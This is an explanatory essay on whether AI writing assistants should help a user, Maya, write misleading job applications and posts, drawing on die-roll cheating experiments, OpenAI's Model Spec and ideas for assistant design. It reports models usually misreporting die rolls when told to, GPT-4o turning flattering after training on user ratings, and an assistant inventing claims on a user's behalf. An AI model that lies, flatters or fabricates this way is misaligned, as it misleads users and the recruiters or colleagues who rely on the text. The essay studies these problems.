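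Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. In the die game, a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the other three models still usually cheated. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's message, forbade the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Warnings this specific are hard to use widely because a company can't write one for every possible lie.

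All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to the assistants Maya could use now. Die rolls are also easier to judge than applications, because the models had the true number, while Maya's assistant may have no information about who led the energy review.

### What OpenAI's rules decide

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as a basis for good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

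According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent means helping people pursue what matters to them. This supports wording Maya's true claims more clearly. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which would normally allow selective emphasis in a job application. Care also means considering the circumstances of people affected, which is a reason to mention fees in a post urging colleagues to move their pensions.

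A false claim conflicts most clearly with harm minimisation, under which the model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. An employer might hire Maya to lead projects because it wrongly believes she led a review. The honesty value, as Newsroom America summarises it, concerns what the model itself knows, does and is uncertain about. It would stop the assistant from assuring Maya that a misleading sentence is accurate, but it applies less directly to a sentence Maya sends in her own name.

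The vague claim is the hardest of the four to settle with these values. Maya wants it, so faithfulness to her intent favours writing it, while concern for the recruiter counts against it. The assistant could support human agency, people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, by telling Maya what a recruiter is likely to infer from the 12% and offering an accurate alternative. This doesn't settle what it should do if she understands and still wants the original.

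The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), similarly complains that many of the examples added in the new version have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz otherwise considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

The new version also covers goals that users don't state. Its section "consider context carefully" explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already warned about assistants that misunderstand a task, such as one that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up her desktop. A stored note that Maya cares about the environment could cause a subtler mistake. The assistant might add "lifelong commitment to sustainability" to her application, thinking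 she would want it, and she might not notice that she had never said it.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that an assistant will follow it either. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed this partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of training could teach an assistant to write misleading posts, because only Maya can rate the draft, not the colleagues it misleads.

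### What an assistant could do

An assistant could ask who will read a text and what they will use it for. If Maya says the post is meant to persuade colleagues to move their pensions, the assistant has a reason to bring up fees. The question would be irritating before every birthday message, so it makes sense to ask only when readers might base a decision on the text. Maya could also give a false answer, and none of the experiments above tested whether such a question makes people's requests more honest. Researchers could test this by giving applicants a set of facts, randomly assigning them to an assistant that asks or one that doesn't, and counting the false claims in the finished applications.

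An assistant could also store instructions about display separately from the user's own goals. Its memory might read "asked for an enthusiastic tone in a post for colleagues, October" instead of "is enthusiastic about green investing". The note should record the occasion rather than a verdict such as "only for show". The assistant could then use the note for Maya's next post but not for her pension. The drawbacks are that Maya has to repeat herself if she does want her pension to match, and that the assistant will sometimes file a remark in the wrong place. A simple test would be to give an assistant the same remark in a public post and in a private question about savings, then check whether its later pension advice differed.

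The assistant could mark every statement in a draft that Maya hadn't supplied herself, so that she could catch the "lifelong commitment" before a recruiter reads it. But checking takes time, and most of the AI-written letters that Cui and colleagues studied went out with little or no editing. She might also approve a flattering inference because she likes it. The employees in an earlier study corrected many of the ratings in AI profiles of their communication style, but we can't tell from this whether people would correct an exaggeration in their own favour.

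Refusing to write false claims is the option with the most direct evidence, since Köbis and colleagues found that a specific prohibition greatly reduced cheating. It would also help keep false claims harder to make than true ones, which is what makes a statement believable. But an assistant can refuse only what it has reason to think is false. If it demanded proof of everything, it would insult honest users and disadvantage those with few documents. It could instead decline to invent details and ask for them, with questions such as "What did you do in the energy review?" Someone who cares about the environment but has had little chance to show it would still make a poor impression.

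Maya could also use another assistant that doesn't ask, or answer the question with a lie, but to lie she would have to type "I led the review" herself. In the die-rolling game, only about 5% of the people who reported their own rolls cheated. However, they may have expected the researchers to check, because the rolls appeared on a screen, and they could earn at most 60 cents, while Maya could get a job.
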